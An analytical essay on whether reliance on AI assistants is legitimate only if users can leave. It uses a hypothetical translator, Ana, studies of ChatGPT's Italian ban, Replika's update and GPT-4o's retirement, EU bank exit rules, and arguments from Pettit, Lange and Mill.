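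Stopping for a short trial is easier than stopping for good, because people can postpone work until the trial ends. The bigger problem is that the people most likely to fail such a trial are the least likely to join it. One student told Oh and colleagues that she would not have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and didn't think she could. Zhao and colleagues admitted only people who would accept $40 a week to abstain. Unlike people in an outage, volunteers can also choose a quiet week and know when they will get the assistant back.

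A useful trial for Ana would have to include the events that make stopping difficult. She would learn little about the diary from a week without the assistant unless she saw her specialist that week, and little about scheduling unless a client moved a deadline.

### Asking for a price

Researchers can survey people about how much they would need to be paid to give up access, an amount known as their willingness to accept. A survey costs less than a trial and can include people who would never agree to stop. In the survey by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, the average price for a month without chatbots was about eleven times the median, so a minority must have asked for a great deal more than the rest.

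Some members of that minority may be dependent, but the price alone can't identify them. It measures how much better life is with the assistant than without it, while the exit test sets a minimum standard for life without it. A well-paid lawyer might want $2,000 a month because the assistant saves her an hour a day, but manage well without it. Someone short of money might accept $40 and then be unable to cope. Judged by price, the lawyer would look dependent and the other person wouldn't.

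People may also ask for too little to give up AI because they underestimate how long their work would take without it, as participants in Oh and colleagues' study often did. A better survey would then ask what they would do instead. Someone who answers "I don't know" may have trouble stopping, even if they name the same price as someone who answers "I'd write the letters myself."

Ana's answers would probably look like this:

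| Test | Client letters | Illness diary | Talking at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating her conversations | none | none | mild or moderate, if she mentions distress |
| Planting mistakes | she fails if she sends a letter unread | shows whether she notices a wrong date | shows nothing about her nights |
| A week without the assistant | she manages, with two extra hours of work | no difficulty, unless she has an appointment | several bad nights |
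| Asking her price | a small sum | a large sum | a large sum |

She might put the same price on the diary and the nights, although she could just about give up the diary and could give up the nights only if she had another assistant. Of these tests, only the week without the assistant would show her how bad the nights are, and she would have to go through them to find out.

### How banks plan to leave a supplier

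Banks depend on outside companies for services such as data storage and payment software, and a bank that suddenly loses one of these suppliers could leave its customers without access to their money. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, therefore regulates how financial companies leave their technology suppliers.

Article 28 requires an exit strategy for every technology service that supports a critical or important function. The company has to identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. It must prepare for the supplier's failure and for a decline in service quality. Exit plans must be documented, "sufficiently tested" and reviewed periodically. Article 30 requires contracts to provide for the return of data in an easily accessible format. Contracts for critical functions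 must also set a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service while the customer moves.

This nearly writes the necessary form of the exit test into law. A bank must ensure that it can leave without disrupting its business or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients, which sets the "as well as now" baseline for those clients.

British rules are somewhat more flexible. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS2/21*, which sets out its expectations of banks and insurers, separates a planned exit from a "stressed exit", such as one after a supplier becomes insolvent. It does not prescribe what the bank should switch to, as long as important services continue within disruption limits the bank has set in advance. This standard is closer to managing "adequately". The bank should start planning before it signs the contract, while it can still choose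 a different supplier, and should define success with measures such as cost, time and functionality. It should test the plan as far as it reasonably can.

The regulator also considered what happens when several companies need to leave the same supplier at the same time. In a 2019 review of insurers, it praised plans to act together with other insurers that used the supplier. The clients of Ana's advice service had no plan to act together.

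Regulators are this strict because a bank's failure would hurt depositors who had no say in its choice of supplier. If Ana's arrangements fail, she bears most of the loss, and her clients face some inconvenience. Holding her to a bank's standard would be excessive, but she could still use the method.

### An exit plan for Ana

Ana's plan could fit on two pages. For each use of the assistant, the plan would name the alternative, list what she needs to keep outside the assistant, and describe a small test.

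For her letters, she would keep a folder of templates and write one letter in ten herself. She would also write down what the assistant has learned, such as what she means by "the usual reminder". *Owned AI* (Zinner, 2026) illustrates why this matters with an invented policy team that keeps all its documents after a contract with an AI supplier ends but can no longer explain the reasoning behind them. For scheduling, she would go through her mail once a month, list the deadlines, and compare her list with the calendar.

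For the diary, she would export her history every month. Before her next appointment, she would write the one-page summary herself from the exported file, keeping the assistant's version as a backup. She would then find out whether the file is readable and includes the dates while she can still fix any problems.

The nights are harder to plan for. At three in the morning it is either noon or early evening where Ana's friend lives, so the time difference is less of an obstacle than the baby. They might manage one call a week, which would leave the other nights uncovered. Ana could ask her doctor about treatment for insomnia, but if there is a waiting list, she has to join it long before she needs to leave the assistant. She should also test this part cautiously, starting with a single night before a day off, because a test that left her unable to work for a week would cause the harm it was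 meant to prevent. The Prudential Regulation Authority similarly tells banks to manage the risks that a test itself creates.

Suppose the upkeep takes an hour a month, or one and a half working days a year. With an up-to-date export, leaving would take her five days instead of nine, so the plan saves four days if she ever has to leave. On average, the upkeep would save her time only if her chance of having to leave in a given year were above 37.5 percent, and most people's chance is surely lower. The better reason for the upkeep is that she can bear to lose five days but not nine. People insure their homes for the same reason, although they expect to pay more in premiums than they get back. And if the provider closed her account before she had exported anything, she might be unable to recover last winter's entries at all.

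### Who should bear the cost

A bank pays for its own exit plan but can negotiate a contract that obliges the supplier to help, whereas Ana must accept the provider's standard terms or go without the service. If making an exit plan were left entirely to her, she would probably put it off until she needed one, as most people do with backups.

It makes sense for the provider to pay for whatever it can build once for everybody, such as automatic monthly exports in a readable format, advance notice before it withdraws a feature, and a transition period in which the assistant keeps entering deadlines after a user has given notice. It could also offer a practice mode that stops helping for a day but still warns the user in the evening if she missed something. The provider would pass some of the cost on in its prices, so people who only ask for recipes would pay a little for exit features they will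 never need. The European rules limit that problem by requiring exit plans only for critical or important functions. An assistant company can't easily tell which uses are critical without studying its users' lives, so it would be better to let users switch these features on themselves.

Ana would have to do the practice herself, because nobody else can keep up her letter writing. But the provider can't reasonably make her pay for obstacles it created, such as an export without dates. Whoever pays for the rest of her health care, rather than the provider, should pay for her insomnia treatment, because she would need it even if she had never used an assistant.

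The provider should not see individual results, whoever pays for the test. A test that shows Ana which uses she can't give up would also show the provider which customers would stay after a price increase. The practice mode should therefore keep its record on her device, and any researcher who runs such tests for a company should give the company only totals, not names.

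## What happened when people lost access

People can lose an assistant through an outage, ban, update or retirement. These forced withdrawals affect people who would never volunteer for a trial. Researchers can treat them as natural experiments by comparing how people did before and after losing access, and sometimes by comparing them with others who kept it.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

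On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and the ban lasted until late that month. Economists studied its effects using GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of every public change. They compared Italian programmers with programmers in nearby countries over the same days. If activity had fallen by 10 percent in Italy and 4 percent in France, they would have attributed only the 6-point difference to the ban.

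Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. That figure comes from one measure, whether a programmer released a finished version of some software that day. Programmers who listed an employer or other organization did so on about 2.4 percent of days, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. The paper found no clear change in broader measures of activity or among programmers who listed no organization. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced this paper with a larger study and found no clear change in overall output.

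Both papers cover only the first days of the ban. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed programmers through all four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it. They counted new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code, and found a loss of output.

| Study | GitHub users | Time covered after the ban began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | about a week and a half | releases down by half for two business days |
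| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second paper | over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | four working days | no clear overall change |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | eight weeks | productivity down 6.4 percent during the ban |

The studies disagree most about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, and that project owners accepted more of their code. They suspect that the ChatGPT of 2023 gave beginners faulty code that they struggled to correct. Bonabi and colleagues found that beginners lost the most productivity. Both findings could be true if beginners benefit at first from having no bad answers to fix, but later get stuck on questions that nobody answers. The two teams also measured different things, and Kreitmeir and Raschky counted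 anyone who had opened an account since 2017 as "less experienced".

A loss of 6.4 percent over twenty working days comes to about a day and a third per programmer, but that average includes programmers who had never opened ChatGPT. If only a quarter of them used it, and the ban affected nobody else, the users lost about 26 percent of their output, or five working days. The exit test depends on whether many people lost a little or a few lost a lot, and the average alone can't show which happened.

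Italians also had substitutes. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, and some of ChatGPT's rivals still worked. Searches for VPNs, which let a user appear to be in another country, jumped within days. Bonabi and colleagues checked whether such workarounds could have distorted their results and concluded that this was unlikely. Still, because the ban removed only one product, it is better evidence about switching than about doing without AI. It also came less than five months after ChatGPT's release, when nobody had two years of personal history stored in it.

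The same study also found that programmers reviewed and discussed each other's code 9.6 percent more when ChatGPT came back, which complicates the worry about human alternatives. The assistant seems to have given people more to discuss, at least in this community.

### A few hours without it

Most outages last hours, and the best measurements of their effects come from the stock market. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors rely on it. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6 percent below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee). The drop was larger for companies that had published news just before or during the outage, when investors had something new to read. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He) found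 a similar drop of 5.6 percent among small investors.

The drop in trading during the ChatGPT outage doesn't show that these investors couldn't trade without it, because volume would have fallen just as far if they had all waited and placed the same orders the next morning. Cheng also told Lee that he doesn't expect one tool's failure to shut down the market, because the big institutions use several tools.

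There are accounts of more recent outages but hardly any measurements. In November 2025 a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. Oh and colleagues cite the news coverage as one reason for running their own planned trial. Nobody appears to have published figures on what workers produced during that outage or any later one. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* describes employees looking for their own fixes during a 34-hour outage, which worried security teams. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper on Reddit discussions of a December 2024 outage, found practical reliance and emotional attachment mixed together.

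Rival assistants probably make these outages less disruptive than the Italian ban, since there are now more of them and they are better. One participant in Oh and colleagues' study already preferred switching from ChatGPT to Grok over asking a person when she wanted another view. A worker like her might get through a ChatGPT outage without learning whether she could manage without an assistant.

### Separating the shock from the lasting cost

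A sudden loss combines two costs that a planned exit would keep apart. One is the shock of having to rearrange everything at once, and the other is the extra work that continues for as long as the person goes without. If *S* is the shock, *w* the weekly cost and *t* the number of weeks, then roughly

> total cost = *S* + *w* × *t*

Suppose Ana loses her assistant without warning and does her letters and scheduling herself. She loses 4.25 working days if the assistant is gone for one week, and 5 if it is gone for four. The three additional weeks add 0.75 of a day, so *w* is a quarter of a day, the two extra hours her letters take each week. The shock is the remaining 4 days. She would need three of them in any exit, to write templates and go through her mail. She loses the fourth because she misses a deadline on the first afternoon, and a warning would have saved her that day.

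An observer who saw only the one-week loss of 4.25 days could overestimate or underestimate the loss over a year, which is 17 days. Multiplying 4.25 by 52 gives 221 days, while treating the week's loss as the total misses nearly 13 days. It therefore helps to have studies of the Italian ban over both four days and four weeks, even though they disagree.

The formula assumes that every week without the assistant is equally hard. This assumption fits Ana's letters better than her nights, which would get harder the longer she went without the assistant. No outage so far has lasted long enough to show such an effect.

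### What people could still do by themselves

How much people lose when they go back to working without AI depends on how much skill they have left. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) covers 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom had an AI tool that suggested replies. When the tool failed, for a few minutes or hours at a time, agents who had used it for only a month were not much faster than before they got it. Agents who had used it for three months still handled chats faster than before. The gain appeared among agents who had followed the tool's suggestions closely, perhaps because they had seen how customers responded. Outages were rare, so the estimates are rough.

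Students can do worse after losing access to an AI assistant. In a randomized experiment published in 2025, Bastani and colleagues gave some high school students in Turkey an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot for mathematics practice. These students did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without a chatbot, but 17 percent worse on a later exam that no one could use it for. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

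The support agents learned from the tool a better way to do work they already had to do, while the students, who were still learning, used the chatbot to skip the work that would have taught them. Ana is closer to the agents because she could write good letters before she had an assistant. If she had started using one in her first month as a translator, her exit might look quite different.

### When Replika changed

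In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Its maker, Luka, responded by removing erotic role play for users everywhere, without warning them. Companions that used to flirt now answered "let's change the subject", and some users who had never paid for the feature said their companion's personality had also changed. On March 24, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

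*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 12,793 posts made in Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023, using software to classify each post by tone.

| | Positive posts per day | Negative posts per day |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 24 | 23 |
| After the change | 60 | 141 |

People were also posting about four times as much, so the share of negative posts is more informative than the number. That share rose by about 11 percentage points, but barely moved over the same weeks of 2022. It stayed high on nearly every day until the data stop at the end of February, so the effect lasted at least almost a month. The study can't show whether it ended when Luka restored the feature.

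Some people were in serious trouble, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. But a sad post is evidence of how someone felt while writing it, not of whether they went to work the next day. A widow may grieve for years while running a household and a business, and a commuter whose car breaks down may have no way to get to work but feel no grief. The dependency scale that Sharma and colleagues applied to conversations concerns inability to function, while most of the Replika evidence concerns grief.

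In a survey from the same paper, De Freitas and colleagues measured grief separately from disappointment. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine that their companion, their favorite app, their pet and several other things had ceased to exist. On a scale up to 100, users expected to be about as disappointed by losing the app as by losing the companion, at 75 for each. But they expected to mourn the companion more than the app or any of the other products. The companion scored 64 for mourning, compared with 47 for a favorite brand and 75 for a pet. These users came from Replika's official online communities, which probably attract its most devoted customers, and they may have been wrong about how they would feel.

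Other companion apps were available, but people had lost a particular companion. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes research by Banks on the closure of another companion app, Soulmate. Some users tried to recreate their companion on a different service. Others thought of it as tied to the app and grieved as if it had died. Whether switching to a rival app offered a way out therefore depended partly on what a user believed the companion was.

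### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed it for most users. After protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days as an option for paying users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that suddenly removing models that people "depended on in their workflows was a mistake", according to The Guardian.

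GPT-4o's return was only partial. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which one the user had picked. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on February 13.

Users kept their accounts, old conversations and saved memories throughout, but they lost the way GPT-4o answered. Portability can't help with that loss, because users can take their history to another model but not the old model's way of answering.

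Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts on X from 381 accounts, written between August 6 and 14, 2025, under the hashtag #keep4o. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model, 13 percent described practical dependence on it, and 6 percent did both. One creative professional called losing GPT-4o without notice a huge blow to business. Willison quotes a Reddit poster who used GPT-4o for creative collaboration and role play and said the change affected "my ability to work and create the way I'm used to". This is a real loss compared with how the poster worked before, but the complaint doesn't show whether they could work adequately with GPT-5.

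A larger study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), also covers the retirement. It draws on 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts under the same hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts clear enough to analyze, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or objecting to the changes. A post could count toward two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
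| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37 percent |
| Its style and the quality of its answers | 31 percent |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29 percent |
| No equivalent alternative | 28 percent |
| Wider social or ethical value | 25 percent |
| Personal help and shared history | 11 percent |

The figures are provisional. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts, and so far one person has checked its classification of reasons on a sample of 200. Agreement between the two was moderate to good for most categories.

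The fourth reason comes closest to a claim about exit, but users who call GPT-5 no equivalent may only mean that it is worse. People in a campaign also have a motive to stress how badly they need what they are asking for, especially after the August protest had worked. Their posts can be sincere and still be what Hirschman calls voice, which is complaining in the hope of improvement. People who are bargaining in this way are poor judges of whether they could leave.

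People who left are mostly missing from the data, because someone who had moved happily to Claude had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o. Only 2.3 percent of the posts were mainly about alternatives, which may therefore understate how many users looked for one. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates demand, because users without a subscription couldn't choose the model.

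*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tests the complaint that GPT-5 was colder and, as its title indicates, rejects it. Even if the complaint is wrong, the users' distress could be real, since people can miss a familiar manner without being able to say what had changed.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research that found a stronger reaction to Replika's change. Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote as if their companion were completely gone. In both cases, people who described the chatbot as someone they were attached to were more likely to show signs of poor mental health. Many users of a general assistant want only a spreadsheet formula, so its average user should be easier to move to a new model. That doesn't make the move easier for someone like Ana, who talks to a general assistant at night.

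### Notice and preservation

Comparing the two removals of GPT-4o isn't a fair test of whether notice reduces distress. Users had essentially no notice in August and about two weeks in February, yet Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement. Notice may have done little to help, but the February removal was also permanent, while the August one lasted days. The people still using GPT-4o in February had also turned down its replacement for six months, so they were probably the most attached.

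After restoring GPT-4o in August 2025, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement, but subscribers got fifteen days' notice. Developers who reach OpenAI's models through their own software did slightly better, because they kept access to an older version of GPT-4o, from November 2024. Four days after the retirement, however, OpenAI withdrew the later version that ChatGPT users had known.

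Anthropic promises developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In November 2025 it also promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released for at least as long as the company exists. This makes a retirement reversible for Anthropic, but it doesn't give users a right to the model. In early 2026, the company did keep one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying users.

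Only 3.5 percent of the GPT-4o protest posts that made a demand called for long-term preservation. Of the same posts, 46 percent called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42 percent for access to GPT-4o, about 12 percent for a fairer transition, with proper notice or an adequate replacement, and 1 percent for compensation. A company that promises notice or storage still has the power to change how a companion behaves. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) considers this power the central moral problem with such products.

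The length of the notice would matter most to Ana if her provider closed the whole service and she had no recent copy of her history. With fifteen days' notice, she might wait a week for an export and then have eight days for five days' work, so she would have to put off nearly all her clients. With sixty, she could do the same work in about one working day out of every eight. She would also have time to try another assistant at night, and could still use the old one if the first attempts went badly.

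## Arguments that reliance is legitimate only if the user can leave

A provider that gives Ana sixty days' notice still decides by itself whether her assistant continues. One argument that reliance is legitimate only if the user can leave is that Ana would otherwise be subject to the provider's discretion. Defenders of this test can also argue that nobody can validly give up their future choices, that people shouldn't lock themselves in before they know how an arrangement will turn out, and that companies stop correcting mistakes when customers can't go elsewhere. Each argument gives Ana a reason to want an exit, but most of them support only a weaker requirement than the test.

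### At the provider's discretion

In *Domination and Subordination*, the republican philosopher Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes with a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Anyone who can interfere at will dominates that person in that choice, even if they never interfere. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government. Even if the employer decides not to, the worker speaks only with the employer's permission.

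Ana's provider can interfere in all these ways. It removes an option when it retires a model and replaces one when an update changes how the assistant answers. It would misrepresent one if it sent her questions to a cheaper model under the old name. The argument from domination then runs:

1. The provider can change or end Ana's assistant at will.
2. If Ana can't leave, this gives the provider power at will over how she runs her life.
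3. Nobody should have that kind of power over another person.
4. So Ana's reliance is legitimate only if she can leave.

The provider may not be interfering with anyone. A baker who closes his shop also removes an option, but few people would say he has interfered with his customers. Niko Kolodny, a critic of Pettit, thinks interference means invading someone's body or property, or leaving her with worse choices than she is entitled to. On that view, whether the provider interferes with Ana would depend largely on what her contract entitles her to.

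Pettit can answer that the baker's power is too limited to matter. He considers domination clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as managing their own affairs. Ana's running her own business is a basic liberty, but her using one particular assistant is not. Provider A has power over only one product as long as she can write her letters herself or take them to assistant B, but if she can do neither, A has power over whether she can answer her clients.

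In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, Lovett defines people as dominated to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them. He counts the burdens of leaving as part of dependence, so reducing those burdens reduces domination. Taylor points out that both Lovett and Pettit think domination at work would end if workers could leave without any burden.

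Taylor illustrates this with a diner who orders the chef's choice at a sushi restaurant. The diner gives the chef discretion over her dinner, but she isn't at his mercy, because she could have eaten elsewhere and they both understand that he won't serve her a burrito. Similarly, Ana can let her assistant decide which messages look urgent without submitting to anyone, as long as she has other ways to handle her mail.

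A user who cannot leave may also start to censor herself. Suppose Ana omits her worst thoughts from her nighttime conversations because she fears that a safety system might close her account. She is adjusting what she says to suit the provider, even though nobody has interfered with her. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) describes a milder case, in which a man shopping for an engagement ring has to browse in private mode so that targeted advertisements don't spoil the surprise. Under Pettit's "eyeball test," people are sufficiently protected if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Ana seems to lack that protection, because she has reason to be careful around the provider's software.

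### Rules and complaints instead of an exit

A law could also free Ana from the provider's discretion. It might require the provider to give a year's notice before ending a service, state its reasons for major changes, and answer complaints before an independent body. The provider could then no longer act at will, and its domination of Ana would shrink or disappear even if she could never leave.

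This objection is serious because it draws on republicans' own views. Pettit thinks laws are necessary and sufficient to protect citizens from domination by one another. He compares them to antibodies, which make a person immune just by being in the blood. Lovett's earlier work goes further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He imagined a powerful group that agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The rules still favor that group, but on his view they reduce domination because its members can no longer do as they please.

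According to the encyclopedia, republicans like Lovett deny that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination at all, because the powerful can withdraw their own promises. A provider's published policy on notice therefore gives Ana less protection than a contract she could enforce.

Taylor considers a similar objection about jobs from the political theorist Nien-hê Hsieh, who argues that workers need a way to contest decisions inside a company because searching for another job is costly and leaving risks poverty. Taylor replies that somebody has to enforce such rights, and an inspector with enough discretion to police a workplace can also demand bribes, pursue a grudge, or go easy on an industry that may later employ her. The state may then replace one form of domination with another. Taylor would rather the state pay for retraining or moving, so that people can leave bad employers without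 an official judging what happens inside the firm.

For AI assistants, Taylor's reply is stronger against some rules than others. A court can enforce a notice period just by comparing two dates. But if a law said that an update must not make an assistant colder, an official would have wide discretion to decide what counts as cold. Policies that help people leave also need officials. If the law requires usable exports, someone has to judge whether A's export is usable, and Taylor admits that the agencies he favors could abuse their powers too. He shows that exit is often the safer remedy, but not that it is the only one. He also accepts that workers may need more voice where competition is very hard to establish.

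European consumer law already combines limits on changes to digital services with a right to leave. Under EU Directive 2019/770, a company that supplies a digital service over time can make changes beyond those needed to meet the contract only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason. If a change makes the service noticeably worse for a consumer, she can end the contract free of charge, unless the company lets her keep the old version at no extra cost. However, this right helps her only if she has an alternative to move to.

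The argument from domination therefore supports a weaker condition than the exit test, because Ana needs only an effective exit or enforceable limits on what the provider can do. Kolodny's own theory also supports a weaker condition. He objects to relations of inferiority but thinks they are less objectionable when people can readily escape them, and also when they are brief, limited in scope, or subject to egalitarian rules.

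Moving to a rival assistant would end A's power over Ana, but nineteenth-century labor republicans would have found this freedom incomplete. They complained that a worker could leave any particular boss but still had to have one. Similarly, if every client came to expect a reply within the hour, Ana might be able to leave any particular provider but still need one. Competition would still protect her as long as the providers acted separately, but switching would no longer help if they all adopted the same restriction in the same month.

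The argument also doesn't cover losses that nobody chooses. If A went bankrupt, Ana could be in serious trouble, but no one would have exercised power over her at will.

### Companions that someone else can rewrite

Ana's nights raise a different problem, because she talks to the assistant much as she used to talk to her friend. Lange argues that the norms of personal relationships, such as commitment and trust, presuppose three conditions:

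- **Independence:** what each party contributes comes from within the relationship, not from an outsider's specifications.
- **Non-control:** no outsider can decide at will how either party behaves in it.
- **Non-substitutability:** no outsider can replace either party while the relationship formally continues.

Ana's friendship meets all three conditions. Upbringing shaped her friend, but nobody can change her friend's temperament overnight. Lange thinks even a child's relationship with a nanny passes. The parents set the nanny's hours and duties, but they can't specify her whole manner, and if they dislike her temperament they have to hire someone else. An AI companion fails all three conditions. The provider specifies its tone, can change that tone at any time, and can put a different model behind the same name and conversation history.

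Lange calls this "unilateral relationship revision power". The provider can change how the AI interacts from outside the interaction, where the user can't hold the provider to account. Ana could ask her friend why she had turned cold, but if she asked the assistant the same thing after an update, the answer would come from a program that had no part in the provider's decision.

Lange objects to designing a product that leads people to expect commitment when its structure can't support that expectation. He compares this to a financial firm that trains its advisers to win clients' deep personal trust but keeps the right to reassign those advisers whenever it likes. Even if the firm gives notice and pays fair compensation, it has encouraged clients to expect a continuity it can't guarantee. Lange also thinks the provider's control meets Pettit's conditions for domination, but this is separate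 from his objection. A provider with the same power that didn't encourage such expectations would still dominate its users, but it wouldn't commit the further wrong Lange describes.

Lange argues that the design produces the expectations even in users who know they are talking to a company's product, and that knowing who is responsible doesn't give users a way to hold that party to account within the relationship. In *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane falls for words that Cyrano feeds to Christian. Even if she had known this, she could not have held Christian to the words, because they weren't his.

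Lange thinks his objection is weaker when users seek companionship from a product that wasn't built for it, such as Ana's general-purpose assistant. But if the provider can foresee such use, it should either design the assistant to discourage it or accept the obligations that come with allowing it.

The wrong Lange describes would remain even if users could leave. Ana could move to B in an afternoon, but B's provider would have the same power over her new companion. Several of his proposed remedies would make a change or departure easier to bear, including notice of updates that alter a companion's personality, an opt-out period, and help with moving. He also wants independent reviews of updates that affect existing relationships. He thinks these measures only partly make up for the lack of accountability.

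Lange also describes a companion to which his objection doesn't apply, one that runs on the user's own machine and whose character she controls. Suppose Ana had one. She might be just as unable to get through a bad week without it, and so fail the exit test, but no provider could rewrite it or take it away. Neither the argument from domination nor Lange's would give grounds to object, because both are about depending on another party's discretion. Ana would have to maintain the companion herself, though, and a failed disk could end it as abruptly as a provider retiring it.

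### Mill and the permanent surrender of choice

John Stuart Mill gave a reason to object to an irreversible arrangement even if the other party never abuses it. In *On Liberty* (1859), he explained why the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. Society normally lets people make their own bargains because it respects their liberty, but a man who sells himself uses his liberty once to give up all later use of it. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free."

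In *Principles of Political Economy*, Mill argued that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but that they judge best from present experience. Someone who binds himself forever decides before he has that experience and can't revise the decision afterward. Mill therefore wanted the law to be very wary of permanent contracts, and to release people from them if they could make a good case to an impartial authority.

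Applied to AI assistants, the argument would be:

1. Society should let people live as they choose because their freedom to choose matters.
2. That reason can't justify a choice that ends their freedom to choose.
3. Someone who becomes unable to stop relying on an assistant has made such a choice.
4. So her having chosen it can't make the reliance legitimate.

The weak step is the third, because Ana's dependence differs from slavery in several ways.

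| | Selling oneself into slavery | Ana's nights with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What the person gives up | All later choices | The ability to get through bad nights without an AI |
| How it happens | By one contract | Over several hundred conversations |
| What keeps the person there | The law and the owner's force | Sleeplessness and having nobody to call |
| Chance of getting out | Only if the owner agrees | Fair, with treatment or new friends |

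People also often give up options for good without objection. They have children, move abroad, or forget a language. These choices limit what they can do later but leave them in charge of the rest of their lives. The philosopher C. L. Ten argued that even servitude would look more like an ordinary restrictive contract if it lasted a limited time and the servant could regain his freedom at intervals. Ana can reconsider every evening, although reconsidering won't by itself help her sleep. Nobody thinks a dialysis patient has sold herself into servitude, though she can't stop her treatment either.

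A defender of the argument can reply that some people hand over much more than Ana has. In Sharma and colleagues' example of severe dependence, a person asks an AI whether to get out of bed. This person keeps every legal right but makes very few choices, and so is much closer to Mill's slave than Ana is, though no owner could stop the person from recovering.

The lack of a contract also makes it harder to defend dependence by saying that the user chose it. Mill's slave at least knew what he was agreeing to, whereas Ana decided each night only to talk for a while and never agreed to become unable to manage her nights alone. This removes one defense of her dependence but doesn't show that the dependence is wrong.

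Mill's treatment of smaller dangers may suit Ana's case better. He thought the state could require sellers to label poisons, since any buyer would want to know that a drug is poisonous. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make legitimate uses expensive and sometimes impossible. A warning label on an assistant would come too early, though, because Ana wasn't at risk when she signed up. She would learn more from an occasional night without the assistant. Mill also thought a warning was enough only for adults who were fully able to reflect. Ana probably isn't at three in the morning, so the assistant should raise the subject during the day.

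### What it is worth to keep a way back

Economists have stated Mill's worry about deciding before experience more precisely. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area when development can't be undone and people will later learn more about its costs and benefits. They showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

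The argument for keeping an exit has a similar structure:

1. Ana doesn't yet know whether relying on an assistant will be good for her.
2. She will find out by relying on it for a while.
3. She can use what she learns only if she is still able to stop.
4. So she should keep a way to stop.

Suppose that two years ago, Ana was deciding whether to hand over her scheduling. The assistant had a 70 percent chance of doing it well, which would be worth $100 to her each quarter, and a 30 percent chance of making mistakes that would leave her $80 worse off each quarter. She would know which after one quarter. But if she had stopped keeping her own calendar by then, she couldn't rebuild it in time to avoid using the assistant for a second quarter.

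> Expected value of one quarter: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 80 = 46
>
> Locked in for two quarters: 2 × 46 = 92

Now suppose she spends $5 worth of time in the first quarter keeping her own calendar as a backup. If the assistant turns out badly, she stops using it and neither gains nor loses anything in the second quarter.

> With a backup: (46 − 5) + 0.7 × 100 = 111

The backup leaves her $19 better off on average. It has a 30 percent chance of saving her $80, which is worth $24, and it costs $5.

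The answer changes if the assistant is more reliable. With a 5 percent chance of a bad result, each quarter is worth $91 on average. Ana can expect $182 if she is locked in and $181 if she keeps the backup, so the backup isn't worth having. In this example, it pays only if the chance of a bad result is above 6.25 percent, which is $5 divided by $80. Under this argument, then, Ana's reason to keep an exit depends on how large the risk is.

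A defender of the exit test can reply that two quarters is a short time. If Ana would otherwise be stuck for eight, the backup could spare her seven bad quarters, or $560. At a 5 percent risk, it would save her $28 on average, well above the $5 it costs for one quarter. But this assumes she learns everything she needs to know in the first quarter, and some harms, such as losing a skill, show up slowly. If she had to maintain the backup for all eight quarters, it would cost $40 and save her at most $28 on average. If she never noticed the harm, the backup would be worth nothing, because she would never use it.

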